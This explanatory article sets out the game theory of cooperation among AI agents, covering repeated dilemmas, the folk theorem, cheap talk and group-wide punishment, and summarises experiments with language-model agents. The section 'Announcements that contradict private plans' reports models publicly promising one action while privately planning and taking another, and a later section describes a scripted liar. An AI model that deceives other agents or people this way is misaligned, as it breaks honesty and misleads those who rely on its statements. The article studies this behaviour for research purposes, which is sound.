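# Communication, coalitions and collective punishment among AI agents: what game theory predicts

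## Repeated social dilemmas and the threat that sustains cooperation

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Fishing fleets that share a stock face one, and so do neighbouring countries that would each like the others to pay for cleaner air. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its standard account, participants can escape such a dilemma without a court or police force if they meet repeatedly and each makes future cooperation conditional on cooperation now.

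The theorems concern abstract "players", which may be people, firms or computer programs. Researchers now apply them to AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals on a user's behalf and increasingly deal with one another. Today most of these agents are built on large language models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas they play only once, so any cooperation among self-interested agents has to come from the setting. It may come from repetition, communication, punishment, coalitions or binding commitments. We start with repetition because most of the other mechanisms strengthen or repair the threat that it makes possible.

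### Two games

Game A is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives the following payoff:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5 | 0 |

G is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and L is the loss to a cooperator whose partner defects; both are 0.5 here. A lone defector gets 1 + G and the exploited player gets −L. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of experiments with people, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) rescale every prisoner's dilemma to this form so that results from games with different stakes can be compared.

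Game B is a public goods game for four players. Each player has one unit, worth 1, and either keeps it or contributes it. Each contributed unit gives 0.4 to every player, including the contributor, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor ends up 0.6 worse off.

| Contributions by the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **Keep** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

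A player gets 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating in Game A, and 0.6 more in Game B, whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. When the players meet only once, each game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone defects and gets 0.

### The grim-trigger condition

In the repeated version, the same players play the game without end, and each sees what all the others did. Game theorists call a single round the stage game. They compare payoffs across rounds using a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 in the next round counts as δ today, a payoff of 1 in the round after that counts as δ², and so on. A low δ can represent either impatience or a low chance that play continues. Experimenters create a low chance of continuing in the laboratory by ending the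 game at random after each round. At δ = 0.8, such a game lasts five rounds on average.

The simplest threat is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and defecting for ever after. Suppose the other player in Game A follows it. A player who keeps cooperating gets 1 in every round, which is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 1.5 at once and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.5, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3. For other payoffs the same steps give δ ≥ G/(1 + G). The loss L drops out, because a player who is sure of the other's strategy never expects to be the victim. (Real players are rarely so sure, and with people L turns out to matter a good deal.)

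In Game B, full cooperation pays 0.6 a round, or 0.6/(1 − δ) in total. A lone defector gets 1.2 once and then nothing, so cooperating pays at least as much as defecting when δ ≥ 0.5. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general rule that the one-off gain from defecting must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the defector's loss in each later round. Agents must be more patient to sustain cooperation in Game B, where the gain and the loss are both 0.6, than in Game A, where the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 1.

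A threat deters only if the players would carry it out. Here they would, because once everyone else defects for good, no player acting alone can do better than to defect too. The strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that they are an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that contain a defection.

Grim trigger is also harsher than patient players need, although shorter punishments require more patience to work. In Game A, a single round of mutual defection followed by a return to cooperation deters a defector once δ reaches 0.5. In Game B, one round is never enough, because the defector gains 0.6 immediately and the 0.6 it loses in the next round is discounted. Two rounds are enough once δ reaches about 0.62.

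Wolitzky points out that when everyone sees everything, there is no obvious reason for the threat to weaken as a group grows. If the total return on a contribution in Game B stays at 1.6 but is spread over more players, the threshold rises from 0.5 with four players to about 0.58 with ten, and it never passes 0.625. Large groups have trouble sustaining cooperation mostly because their members don't see everything that happens.

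### The folk theorem

Grim trigger in these two games is a special case of the folk theorem, a much broader result that got its name because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it. Later work usually cites the version that Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*.

Their statement uses a floor for each player, which is the payoff the player gets by replying as well as possible when all the others act to hurt that player as much as they can. Fudenberg and Maskin call it the reservation value, and textbooks usually call it the "minmax payoff". In Game A, the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too, so the floor is 0. In Game B, the worst the other three players can do is contribute nothing, and the floor is again 0. Both floors equal the payoff in the one-shot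 equilibrium, so grim trigger already imposes the harshest punishment available. In other games the floor is below the one-shot equilibrium payoff, and players who want to hold someone to it must take actions that hurt themselves.

The theorem applies to any combination of average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of play and that gives each of them more than the floor. If δ is close enough to 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game yields exactly those payoffs. Two players need no further condition. For three or more, Fudenberg and Maskin add "full dimensionality", which requires the set of payoffs above the floor to have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the group can raise one player's payoff without also raising another's.

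The proof needs this condition so that the group can reward those who punish a defector without also rewarding the defector. When a player defects, the others hold that player to the floor for long enough to wipe out the gain, and anyone who fails to take part becomes the next target. After the punishment, those who carried it out receive a small bonus in every later round. Fudenberg and Maskin construct a three-player game where such selective rewards are impossible because all three players always receive the same payoff. The floor in that game is 0, but every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players at least 1/4 on average, however patient they are. Game B meets the condition because each player's contribution shifts the four payoffs in a different direction.

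An older and simpler theorem is often enough for dilemmas like Games A and B. James Friedman showed in 1971 that patient players can sustain any payoffs they all prefer to those of a one-shot equilibrium by reverting to that equilibrium after a defection. Tewolde and colleagues base their theorem about repetition among AI agents on this kind of strategy.

The folk theorem covers many outcomes besides steady cooperation. In Game A, for example, the players could both cooperate in one round out of three, while in the other two player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. Player 1 would then average 4/3 and player 2 would average 0. A slight shift in player 2's favour would raise its average just above the floor of 0 and make the pattern an equilibrium for sufficiently patient players. Player 2 accepts the exploitation because refusing it would bring 0 forever.

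### Defection remains an equilibrium

Permanent defection by everyone is also an equilibrium at every δ. If the others will defect whatever happens, a cooperator in Game A loses 0.5 a round and changes nothing. Tewolde and colleagues attach the same caveat to their theorem. The folk theorem shows what patient players could sustain, but it gives no reason to expect that they will sustain it. Experiments showed some time ago that agents don't necessarily cooperate just because cooperation is an equilibrium.

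Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in 15 experimental papers. They used these data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the opening round when G = L = 0.5, as in Game A and an early experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan. The table gives the estimates, in per cent, for people playing their first, seventh and fifteenth repeated game.

| δ | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
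|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 49 | 50 |
| 0.895 | 62 | 69 | 81 |

Experienced players react strongly to δ, in the direction the theory predicts, while beginners hardly react. But at δ = 0.5, well above the threshold of 1/3, about half of the experienced players still open with defection. The figures come from a smooth statistical model fitted to games with many different payoffs, so they cannot show whether behaviour jumps at the threshold. Averaged over the actual experiments, people in their fifteenth game cooperated in 53% of opening rounds where cooperation was an equilibrium and in 17% where it was not.

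The neglected loss L explains part of the gap. Suppose a player in Game A thinks the other is equally likely to follow grim trigger or permanent defection. Grim trigger is then the better choice only if δ ≥ (G + L)/(1 + G + L), which is 0.5 in Game A. When this condition holds, game theorists call cooperation risk dominant. More generally, cooperation in Game A is worth the risk only if the player believes the other follows grim trigger with probability at least 0.5(1 − δ)/δ. This minimum is 1 at δ = 1/3, 0.5 at δ = 0.5 and 0.125 at δ = 0.8. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that where cooperation is risk dominant, people cooperate more as the minimum falls. Even so, most people defected in some of the experiments that met this stricter condition.

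### What the players observe

Everything so far assumes perfect monitoring, in which each player sees every past action. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) contrasts this with two noisier alternatives, public and private monitoring. In Game B, public monitoring would mean that all four players see the same imperfect signal, such as a rough estimate of the total contributed. Under private monitoring, each player would get a separate estimate and not know what the others saw.

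*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that the folk theorem still holds under public monitoring. Its central condition is that one player's defection must be statistically distinguishable from another's. A rough reading of the total fails this condition when all four players in Game B are cooperating, because a missing unit affects the reading in the same way whoever kept it.

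Private monitoring makes punishment hard to coordinate. A player who gets a bad reading cannot tell whether the others got one too, and if they did not, they will mistake the punishment for a new defection. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) gives the lack of a common signal as the main reason a general folk theorem for this case took so long to prove. Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved one in 1998 by letting the players tell each other what they had seen, and Takuo Sugaya later proved one without any communication. On networks, where players see only their neighbours' moves, the results depend on who can talk to whom. According to the overview in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025), early theorems assumed that every player could address the whole group, while later ones need only messages between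 neighbours.

These theorems fix the number of players and then take δ as close to 1 as the proof requires, which can be very close when signals are poor. *An Anti-Folk Theorem* instead studies large games in which the signals reveal almost nothing about any one player. Equilibrium play in every round of these games must come close to an equilibrium of the stage game, so in a social dilemma nearly everyone defects.

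Players may not know δ precisely. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies which equilibria survive if they must not depend on its exact value. With perfect monitoring, most of the folk theorem survives. However, deliberate randomising becomes hard to enforce, and equilibria rely on it more as monitoring gets worse. Grim trigger in Game A involves no randomising and works at every δ from 1/3 up.

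### Why a known last round unravels cooperation

Suppose both players in Game A know they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, neither can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. In round nine, both know they will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so neither can credibly threaten to punish defection, and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Defection in every round is therefore the only equilibrium outcome, and the same is true if they know they will play a thousand rounds.

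The argument fails when the game ends at random, because another round may always follow. Tewolde and colleagues consider it crucial that players do not know when the repetition ends, and they gave their AI agents an 80% chance of continuing after each round.

Cooperation can still survive a fixed horizon if the stage game has several equilibria, because players can threaten to finish on a bad one. Benoît and Krishna (1998) bring finite and infinite repetition together in a single model. The threat is unavailable in Games A and B, which have one equilibrium each. Doubt about the other player is a more promising way to sustain cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose a small probability that a player is "crazy", for instance someone who cooperates until the first defection, even near the end, when that makes no sense. A rational player then has reason to cooperate until late in the game,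 in the hope of facing such a partner. With the right form of craziness, however improbable, a long enough two-player game can sustain approximately all the outcomes in the folk theorem.

Some people cooperate early in a repeated game even when they know which round is the last. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) found that the game's parameters significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start, although reasoning backward from the last round implies that they should make no difference. Cooperation still typically collapses near the end of such games. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette reports that people cooperate more in prisoner's dilemmas with random endings than in those with fixed endings, but it also describes a public goods experiment in which average contributions were no higher under random endings and only the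 final drop differed.

### What the theorem leaves open

The folk theorem assumes that the players have settled on one of very many equilibria. Wolitzky calls the problem of how they do so the "missing choreographer" problem, a phrase borrowed from the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, and knows of no work on whether it gets worse in larger groups when games repeat. The obvious remedy is for players to talk before play, if they have reason to believe what they hear.

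The theorem also assumes that a defector stays and keeps playing with those who know about the defection. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies anonymous players who can leave and start again with a stranger. In Game A, a player who defects, leaves and finds a new cooperator every time earns 1.5 per round, while an honest player earns 1. The paper proposes starting every new partnership with some deliberately poor rounds, so that players lose payoff whenever they start over. Honest newcomers lose it too. Letting the next partner learn of a past defection might deter defectors with less lost payoff.

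Under grim trigger in Game B, each of the three innocent players loses 0.6 a round, the same as the defector. Punishing only the defector would spare them, but someone has to carry out the punishment, and each would rather leave that to the others. All four players would also gain by agreeing to forget the defection and resume cooperating, and a defector who foresees such an agreement has little to fear.

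Equilibrium means only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Fudenberg and Maskin's proofs let the players ignore simultaneous defections, which doesn't affect whether their strategies form an equilibrium. But if two players in Game B defected together every round and the other two ignored it, the defectors would get 0.8 each instead of 0.6, and the remaining contributors would get −0.2 each. Players in the standard model also can't make binding promises. If they could bind themselves to cooperate on condition that the others do the same, they might not need future rounds to sustain cooperation.

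## Cheap talk before play

A repeated game between patient players has many equilibria and no built-in way to choose among them, so the players may try to agree on one by talking first. Game theorists call this cheap talk when the messages don't directly affect payoffs, they bind nobody, and the listener can't verify them. A player who plans to defect can promise to cooperate as easily as an honest one can, so a sensible listener asks what the speaker would gain by lying.

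### Shared interests

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker knows a fact that a listener needs, and the listener makes a decision that affects them both. In their best-known example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants the action to equal the number, while the speaker wants it to be higher by a fixed amount b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they want.

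Full honesty can't be an equilibrium here, because if the listener took reports at face value, the speaker would add b to each one. Vague reports can be an equilibrium. With b = 0.1, there is one in which the speaker reports only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the listener responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so she doesn't care which report she makes. Speakers with lower numbers prefer 0.15 and those with higher numbers prefer 0.65, so nobody gains by misreporting. A smaller b allows finer categories, and no informative equilibrium exists once b reaches 1/4.

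An uninformative equilibrium, usually called babbling, always exists, whatever the players' interests. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker loses nothing by talking at random, and the listener then has no reason to pay attention. Adding a round of talk therefore never removes an outcome that was an equilibrium without it. Anyone who predicts that talk will help must assume something extra, usually that the players share a language and take statements literally unless they see a reason not to.

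### When to believe a stated intention

Players in Games A and B have no private facts to report, so they can only talk about what they will do. In their 1996 survey *Cheap Talk*, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin described two properties such a statement can have. It is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to do what she said. It is self-signalling if she would want the listener to believe it only if it were true.

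The usual illustration is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) gives language models a version in which each player gets 5 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets 0. Hunting stag is the best reply to a partner who hunts stag, so the game isn't a social dilemma. It has two equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare.

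The message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing in this game. A listener who believes this message will hunt stag, and the speaker then gets 5 by keeping her word and 3 by breaking it. Talk could therefore move the pair from the worse equilibrium to the better one.

Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that the statement may carry no information. A speaker who plans to hunt hare gets 3 if her partner hunts stag and 1 if he doesn't, so she also wants him to believe that she will hunt stag. She would therefore make the same announcement as a speaker who does plan to hunt stag, and the listener learns nothing from it. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the statement is self-committing but not self-signalling. They granted that the argument had force but still suspected that talk would help.

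One reply to Aumann is that a speaker who expects her partner to believe her has no reason to plan on hare. His argument applies to someone who settles on hare out of caution before she speaks. Gary Charness tested this with people in 2000 by varying the order of message and choice. Talk worked well when speakers sent their message before choosing an action, and much less well when they chose first.

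Aumann's objection also depends on the payoffs. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player stag hunt in which everyone gets 10 if all four hunt stag. Otherwise the stag hunters get 0. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do. In this version, a player who plans to hunt hare gains nothing by falsely announcing "stag", and so has no motive to mislead the others or to be honest with them.

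### Game A, played once and played repeatedly

In one-shot Game A, "I will cooperate" fails both tests. The speaker gets 0.5 more by breaking her word, whatever the listener does. She also wants the listener to cooperate whatever she plans to do, since his cooperation raises her payoff by 1.5. Defection remains the better choice whatever the players say, so talk should not change what they do. The same is true of one-shot Game B, where a player always earns 0.6 more by keeping the unit.

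Repetition changes this. Suppose the players of Game A choose between grim trigger and permanent defection, with δ = 0.8. Their average payoffs per round are as follows.

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 1 | −0.1 |
| **Always defect** | 0.3 | 0 |

Choosing a strategy for the repeated dilemma is itself a stag hunt. The promise "I will cooperate for as long as you do" is now self-committing, because a speaker who is believed averages 1 by keeping it and 0.3 by always defecting. It isn't self-signalling, because a speaker who plans to always defect also gains from being believed, averaging 0.3 instead of 0. Aumann's objection therefore applies at any δ.

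But a patient listener doesn't need much convincing. At δ = 0.8, a one-in-eight chance that the other player follows grim trigger is enough to make it worth the risk, though less patient players need to be surer. So the theory leaves talk a real but limited job in repeated dilemmas. It can raise beliefs enough to select cooperation where cooperation is already an equilibrium, and it should do this most easily among the players who are most patient. (If the channel stays open after a defection, players can also use it to talk one another out of the punishment, which is a separate problem.)

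### People keep promises they could break

Human behaviour contradicts the prediction that talk has no effect on cooperation in one-shot games. In a 1995 meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992, David Sally found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation in one-shot dilemmas by more than 45 percentage points on average. The effect in repeated games was no larger, at about 40 points.

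Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of 45 effect sizes again found a large average effect, of about one standard deviation. Face-to-face discussion had a much stronger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46). The figure for written messages is the relevant one for software agents, which mostly exchange text.

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studies promises in a game where player A can take a safe outcome that gives both players $5 or can trust player B. A trusted B can keep $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 with probability 5/6. A selfish B would keep the $14. Without messages, 44% of Bs chose to roll. When Bs could first send A a written note, 67% did, and the share of As who trusted them rose from 56% to 74%.

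Charness and Dufwenberg attribute this to guilt. B's promise raises A's expectations, and B dislikes disappointing expectations he knows A holds. In an experiment published in 2008, Christoph Vanberg tried to separate this guilt from a plain dislike of breaking one's word. After the messages, some players switched to a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. The new partner's expectations were just as high, but players honoured other people's promises less often than their own, which suggests that guilt about expectations does not fully explain why people keep promises.

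Both explanations work by changing the payoffs. If breaking a promise always lowers a player's payoff by more than 0.5 through guilt or lost self-respect, cooperation becomes the better choice in Game A whatever the partner does. If the payoff falls only when the partner cooperated, cooperation is the best reply to cooperation but not to defection, and the one-shot dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Talk can then help the players settle on mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection. Consistent with this, John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes reported in 1988 that promises were associated with more cooperation only in groups where every member had promised.

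Talk also helps people in ordinary coordination games. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game*, by Hallers-Haalboom, de Jaegher and colleagues, reports this effect in a stag hunt whose payoffs the students had to learn by playing repeatedly.

It is harder to explain how a tendency to trust non-binding promises could last. In Arthur Robson's 1990 account, a few newcomers to a population of defectors prosper if they recognise one another by a new signal and cooperate only among themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, later newcomers can copy the signal and defect, and they do better still. In a stag hunt, copying the signal and defecting brings no gain, so cooperation lasts.

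*Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) models this kind of competition. Individuals can signal an intention to cooperate before a donation game, a form of prisoner's dilemma in which one player gives up some payoff to benefit the other. Some strategies ignore the signals, while others respond to them and lose a little payoff for the mental effort. Talk alone can sustain cooperation when individuals interact within a fixed network of neighbours, because conditional cooperators protect the unconditional ones from liars, but not when anyone may meet anyone anonymously. An open market of anonymous software agents would look more like the second case.

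### One word among four language models

Madmoun and Lahlou tested whether language models can coordinate by talking. Four different models, all released in 2024, played the four-player stag hunt described above for three rounds. Without communication they never cooperated. When each agent could broadcast a single word before choosing, cooperation rose to 48.3%, according to the version published in March 2026.

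A revised version by Madmoun and Lahlou gives 96.7% for the same comparison, which is double the published figure, allowing for rounding. That looks more like a corrected count than a new result, and two other results support the higher rate. In groups made up of two pairs of related models, agents with the one-word channel earned 30.0 points over three rounds in every trial, the maximum, which is possible only if everyone hunts stag every time. *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, a follow-up by El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), repeated the basic set-up with the same four models over five rounds, and the agents hunted stag in 89% of their choices.

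"Stag" made up 73% of messages in cooperative rounds, and vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. We would expect this if players rely on literal meaning to escape babbling. However, the prompt asked each agent for a message that would help it coordinate with the others, so the experiment tested whether models can use a channel after being told its purpose. Groups of related models also reached 52.2% without any talk, presumably because similar models make similar guesses.

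Specific messages also did better in a public goods game that pays nothing until the group has invested enough. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compared kinds of messages between small models and found that numerical commitments raised cooperation substantially, while slogans helped only a little. The group can also check a stated number against the actual contribution afterwards.

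### Talk helps even where it should be unnecessary

The theory predicts different effects in different games, so a good test holds the models fixed and varies the payoffs. Lorè and colleagues did this with four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had 19,200 pairs of agents each play ten rounds of one of four games, without telling the agents how many rounds there would be. In half the pairs, each agent sent one sentence before every choice.

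The prisoner's dilemma in this set has G = 1 and L = 0.5 on the scale used for Game A, so the temptation to defect is twice as large. In snowdrift, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In harmony, cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The table shows how often agents cooperated, in per cent.

| Game | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 58.6 | 82.1 |
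| Snowdrift | 61.6 | 84.4 |
| Stag hunt | 70.6 | 89.1 |
| Harmony | 70.5 | 89.9 |

Talk raised cooperation by about 20 points in all four games. Theory can explain the rise in the stag hunt and the repeated dilemma as a choice between equilibria, but not the rise in the harmony game, where a payoff-maximising agent would cooperate without talking. The similar size of the four effects suggests that much of the gain has little to do with incentives.

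Messages raised cooperation by mostly stopping agents from alternating mechanically between actions, which makes no sense in any of these games. Without messages, 91.5% of the Qwen agents and 83.2% of the Granite agents changed their action after every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised Qwen's cooperation from 43.7% to 90.5%, and that of Falcon, which alternated much less, from 70.5% to 79.8%. In the stag hunt, Falcon's cooperation didn't change.

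Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games with the history fixed and replaced only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message cut the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points, and four irrelevant sentences about facts such as the colour of the sky cut it by 7.4. For Falcon, the irrelevant text reduced switching slightly more than the real message did. Content did affect Qwen's behaviour in another comparison, where the same irrelevant sentences made it less steady when the prompt presented them as the partner's words.

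Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had already found that communication made cooperation steadier in a repeated prisoner's dilemma for most combinations of model and framing, although their prompts told agents to treat messages with caution. Steadier play is useful because an agent can't condition its cooperation on an erratic partner's behavior. But it isn't evidence that agents consider whether a speaker has a reason to keep a promise when they decide how much weight to give it.

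### Agents that signal stag and hunt hare

A listener who weighs promises should stop believing a speaker who keeps breaking them. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou tested this by replacing one of the four stag hunters with a script that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. Computer scientists call such a component Byzantine. The whole study included 720 trials with models from six families.

A group with such a member can't catch a stag, so only the other three agents' choices are informative. They chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth and last. Once an agent expects the liar to continue, hunting stag earns 0 and hunting hare earns 3, so the remaining cooperation was a mistake. It came mainly from Qwen and Llama, which kept responding to friendly messages from the group and averaged 0.45 a round. Mixtral and DeepSeek nearly always switched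 to hare permanently and averaged 2.42.

El Mir and colleagues describe these as stable types of model. The evidence is good for Qwen and Mixtral. GPT-4o, however, permanently abandoned cooperation in every relevant trial with four players but in fewer than half of those with five or six.

A liar who hunts hare only half the time is harder to respond to. If the other two agents keep hunting stag, a third who joins them can expect 5 points, more than the certain 3 from hunting hare. Agents cooperated in 61% of their choices against this opponent, and the group caught a stag in 12% of rounds. The liar earned 2.64 points a round and the others earned 2.37.

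The same study also ran games without a liar in which it limited whose messages each agent could see. When agents in a ring knew they could see only their two neighbours' messages, 35% of their choices were stag. When the researchers hid the messages without mentioning it, cooperation was perfect. El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents give up because they reason about what they can't see. That is plausible, since hunting stag is safe only if all four agents expect it. But the prompt that disclosed the limits also asked "Is it safe to cooperate?", and the version that didn't disclose them left out the number of players and also hid the past actions of the players whose messages were hidden. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing about the limits from the effect of the hint in the prompt.

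### Announcements that contradict private plans

Experiments with scripted liars test how models respond to deception, but not how often models deceive one another unprompted. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds of one of six games. In each round, every agent wrote down a private plan, made a public announcement after hearing those made before it, and then chose an action. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick.

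How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke one in weakest link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group and interests largely coincide. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% of its announcements in that game and 96.7% in the diner's dilemma, where five people split a restaurant bill and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. These results roughly match what Crawford and Sobel's work suggests. Llama fits the pattern less well, because it broke only 10.2% of its announcements in a fishing game where overuse destroys the stock, even though that game is a real dilemma.

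In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan. The models wrote these plans on request, and the prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. So the figure shows that the breaches matched a stated plan, but it may overstate how often agents would lie without that prompting.

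Agents can break an announcement by cooperating as well as by defecting. In the diner's dilemma, everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. Five GPT agents typically announced cheap, ordered expensive and got 2.00 each. Five Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced expensive, ordered cheap and averaged 2.99. Agents can also become honest without cooperating. In groups that mixed Claude and GPT, both models began by falsely announcing cheap in about 90% of cases. By the fourth round they all truthfully announced expensive and kept ordering it. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2.00.

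In groups that mixed Llama with another model, some agents did clearly worse than others. A single Llama agent among four GPT agents averaged 0.82, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Shi and colleagues report in the conference abstract that the largest gap in any mixed group was 5.00 points.

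Their explanation is that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment to coordinate on, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk. A simpler possibility is that a lone Llama agent might order cheap whatever the others announce, since agents in the all-Llama groups ordered cheap even when the others had announced expensive. Some evidence favours the original explanation, though. When the Llama agent spoke last, after all four others, its average payoff fell further, to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. An agent that ignored the others' announcements should have done about equally well in either position, unless its own announcement changed what the others ordered.

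## Punishing the whole group for one defection

Agents that can't rely on one another's announcements can still respond to what the others do. Under grim trigger in Game B, one player's defection makes all four stop contributing. People often call this collective punishment, but that phrase can mean either a punishment that falls on everyone, including those who did nothing wrong, or one that everyone helps to carry out, such as a boycott of a single cheat. This section is about the first kind, which we call group-wide punishment. Its main advantage is that nobody needs to know who defected.

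### Price wars

Firms in a cartel agree to hold back output to keep the price high, but each gains by secretly selling more. Green and Porter (1982), in *Noncooperative Collusion Under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel whose members observe the market price but not one another's output. The price falls both when a member cheats and when demand is weak.

The firms in this model agree on a trigger price and restrict output as long as the market price stays above it. If the market price drops below it, they all sell freely for a fixed number of rounds, which reduces every firm's profit, and then restrict output again.

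With a suitable trigger and a long enough price war, no firm gains by cheating. The firms know this, so when the price collapses, they know that weak demand is the cause. They have to fight the price war anyway, because if the cartel excused low prices, its members would have no reason to keep to the agreement. Noise therefore leads to group-wide punishment of innocent players even when the threat of punishment deters all cheating.

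### Contagion among strangers

A price war needs a signal that everyone sees. Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only what has happened to them. Suppose the members of a large group meet in random pairs each round to play Game A. They can't recognise one another, and each sees only their own partner's action. Each member cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone.

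A single defection spreads quickly through such a group. The defector's partner starts defecting in the next round, and the number of defectors roughly doubles each round while it is small. In a group of 100, about half the players are defecting after six rounds and more than 90 after eight. A group of 1,000 takes only three or four rounds longer. The original defector soon meets mostly other defectors. Since the delay grows only with the logarithm of the group's size N, players need relatively little patience. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) gives the requirement that (1 − δ) log N be small.

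Players must also be willing to spread the punishment by defecting after they meet a defection. They may prefer to keep cooperating, since that slows the collapse of cooperation and preserves some cooperative partners for later. Kandori's construction deals with this by making L, the loss from cooperating with a defector, large enough. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) adjusts the severity of the punishment so that the scheme works for other payoffs too.

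### What errors do

Kandori himself thought contagion fragile, because a single mistake would set it off. The risk grows quickly with group size. If each agent errs independently 5% of the time and any visible error triggers punishment, the probability of a round without punishment is 0.81 for 4 agents, 0.36 for 20 and 0.006 for 100.

Ellison showed in reply that contagion can survive small amounts of noise if the punishment sometimes ends and the group starts afresh, though this takes more patience. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that with a fixed error rate, randomly matched players who can't talk cannot cooperate when (1 − δ) times the fourth root of N is large, even if they recognise their partners. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky study forms of contagion that tolerate some defections. They find that welfare falls faster as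 noise increases in a community that uses them than in a fixed partnership, so community enforcement is better suited to dealings where little is at stake.

The obvious fix is a more lenient trigger. Suppose each player in Game B accidentally fails to contribute 5% of the time, and everyone sees how many units are missing but not whose. The group stops contributing for good once the number of missing units in a round reaches the trigger. As before, each contribution returns 1.6 in total, however many players share it. For each group size, the table gives the trigger that works at the lowest δ and the average length of a game with that δ.

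| Players | Missing units that trigger punishment | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.61 | 2.6 rounds |
| 20 | 3 | 0.966 | 29 rounds |
| 100 | 14 | 0.99993 | 15,000 rounds |

Without errors, the required δ would be only 0.50, 0.61 and 0.62. So leniency helps a group of 20, which could not sustain cooperation at any δ if it reacted to one or two missing units, but it does little for a group of 100.

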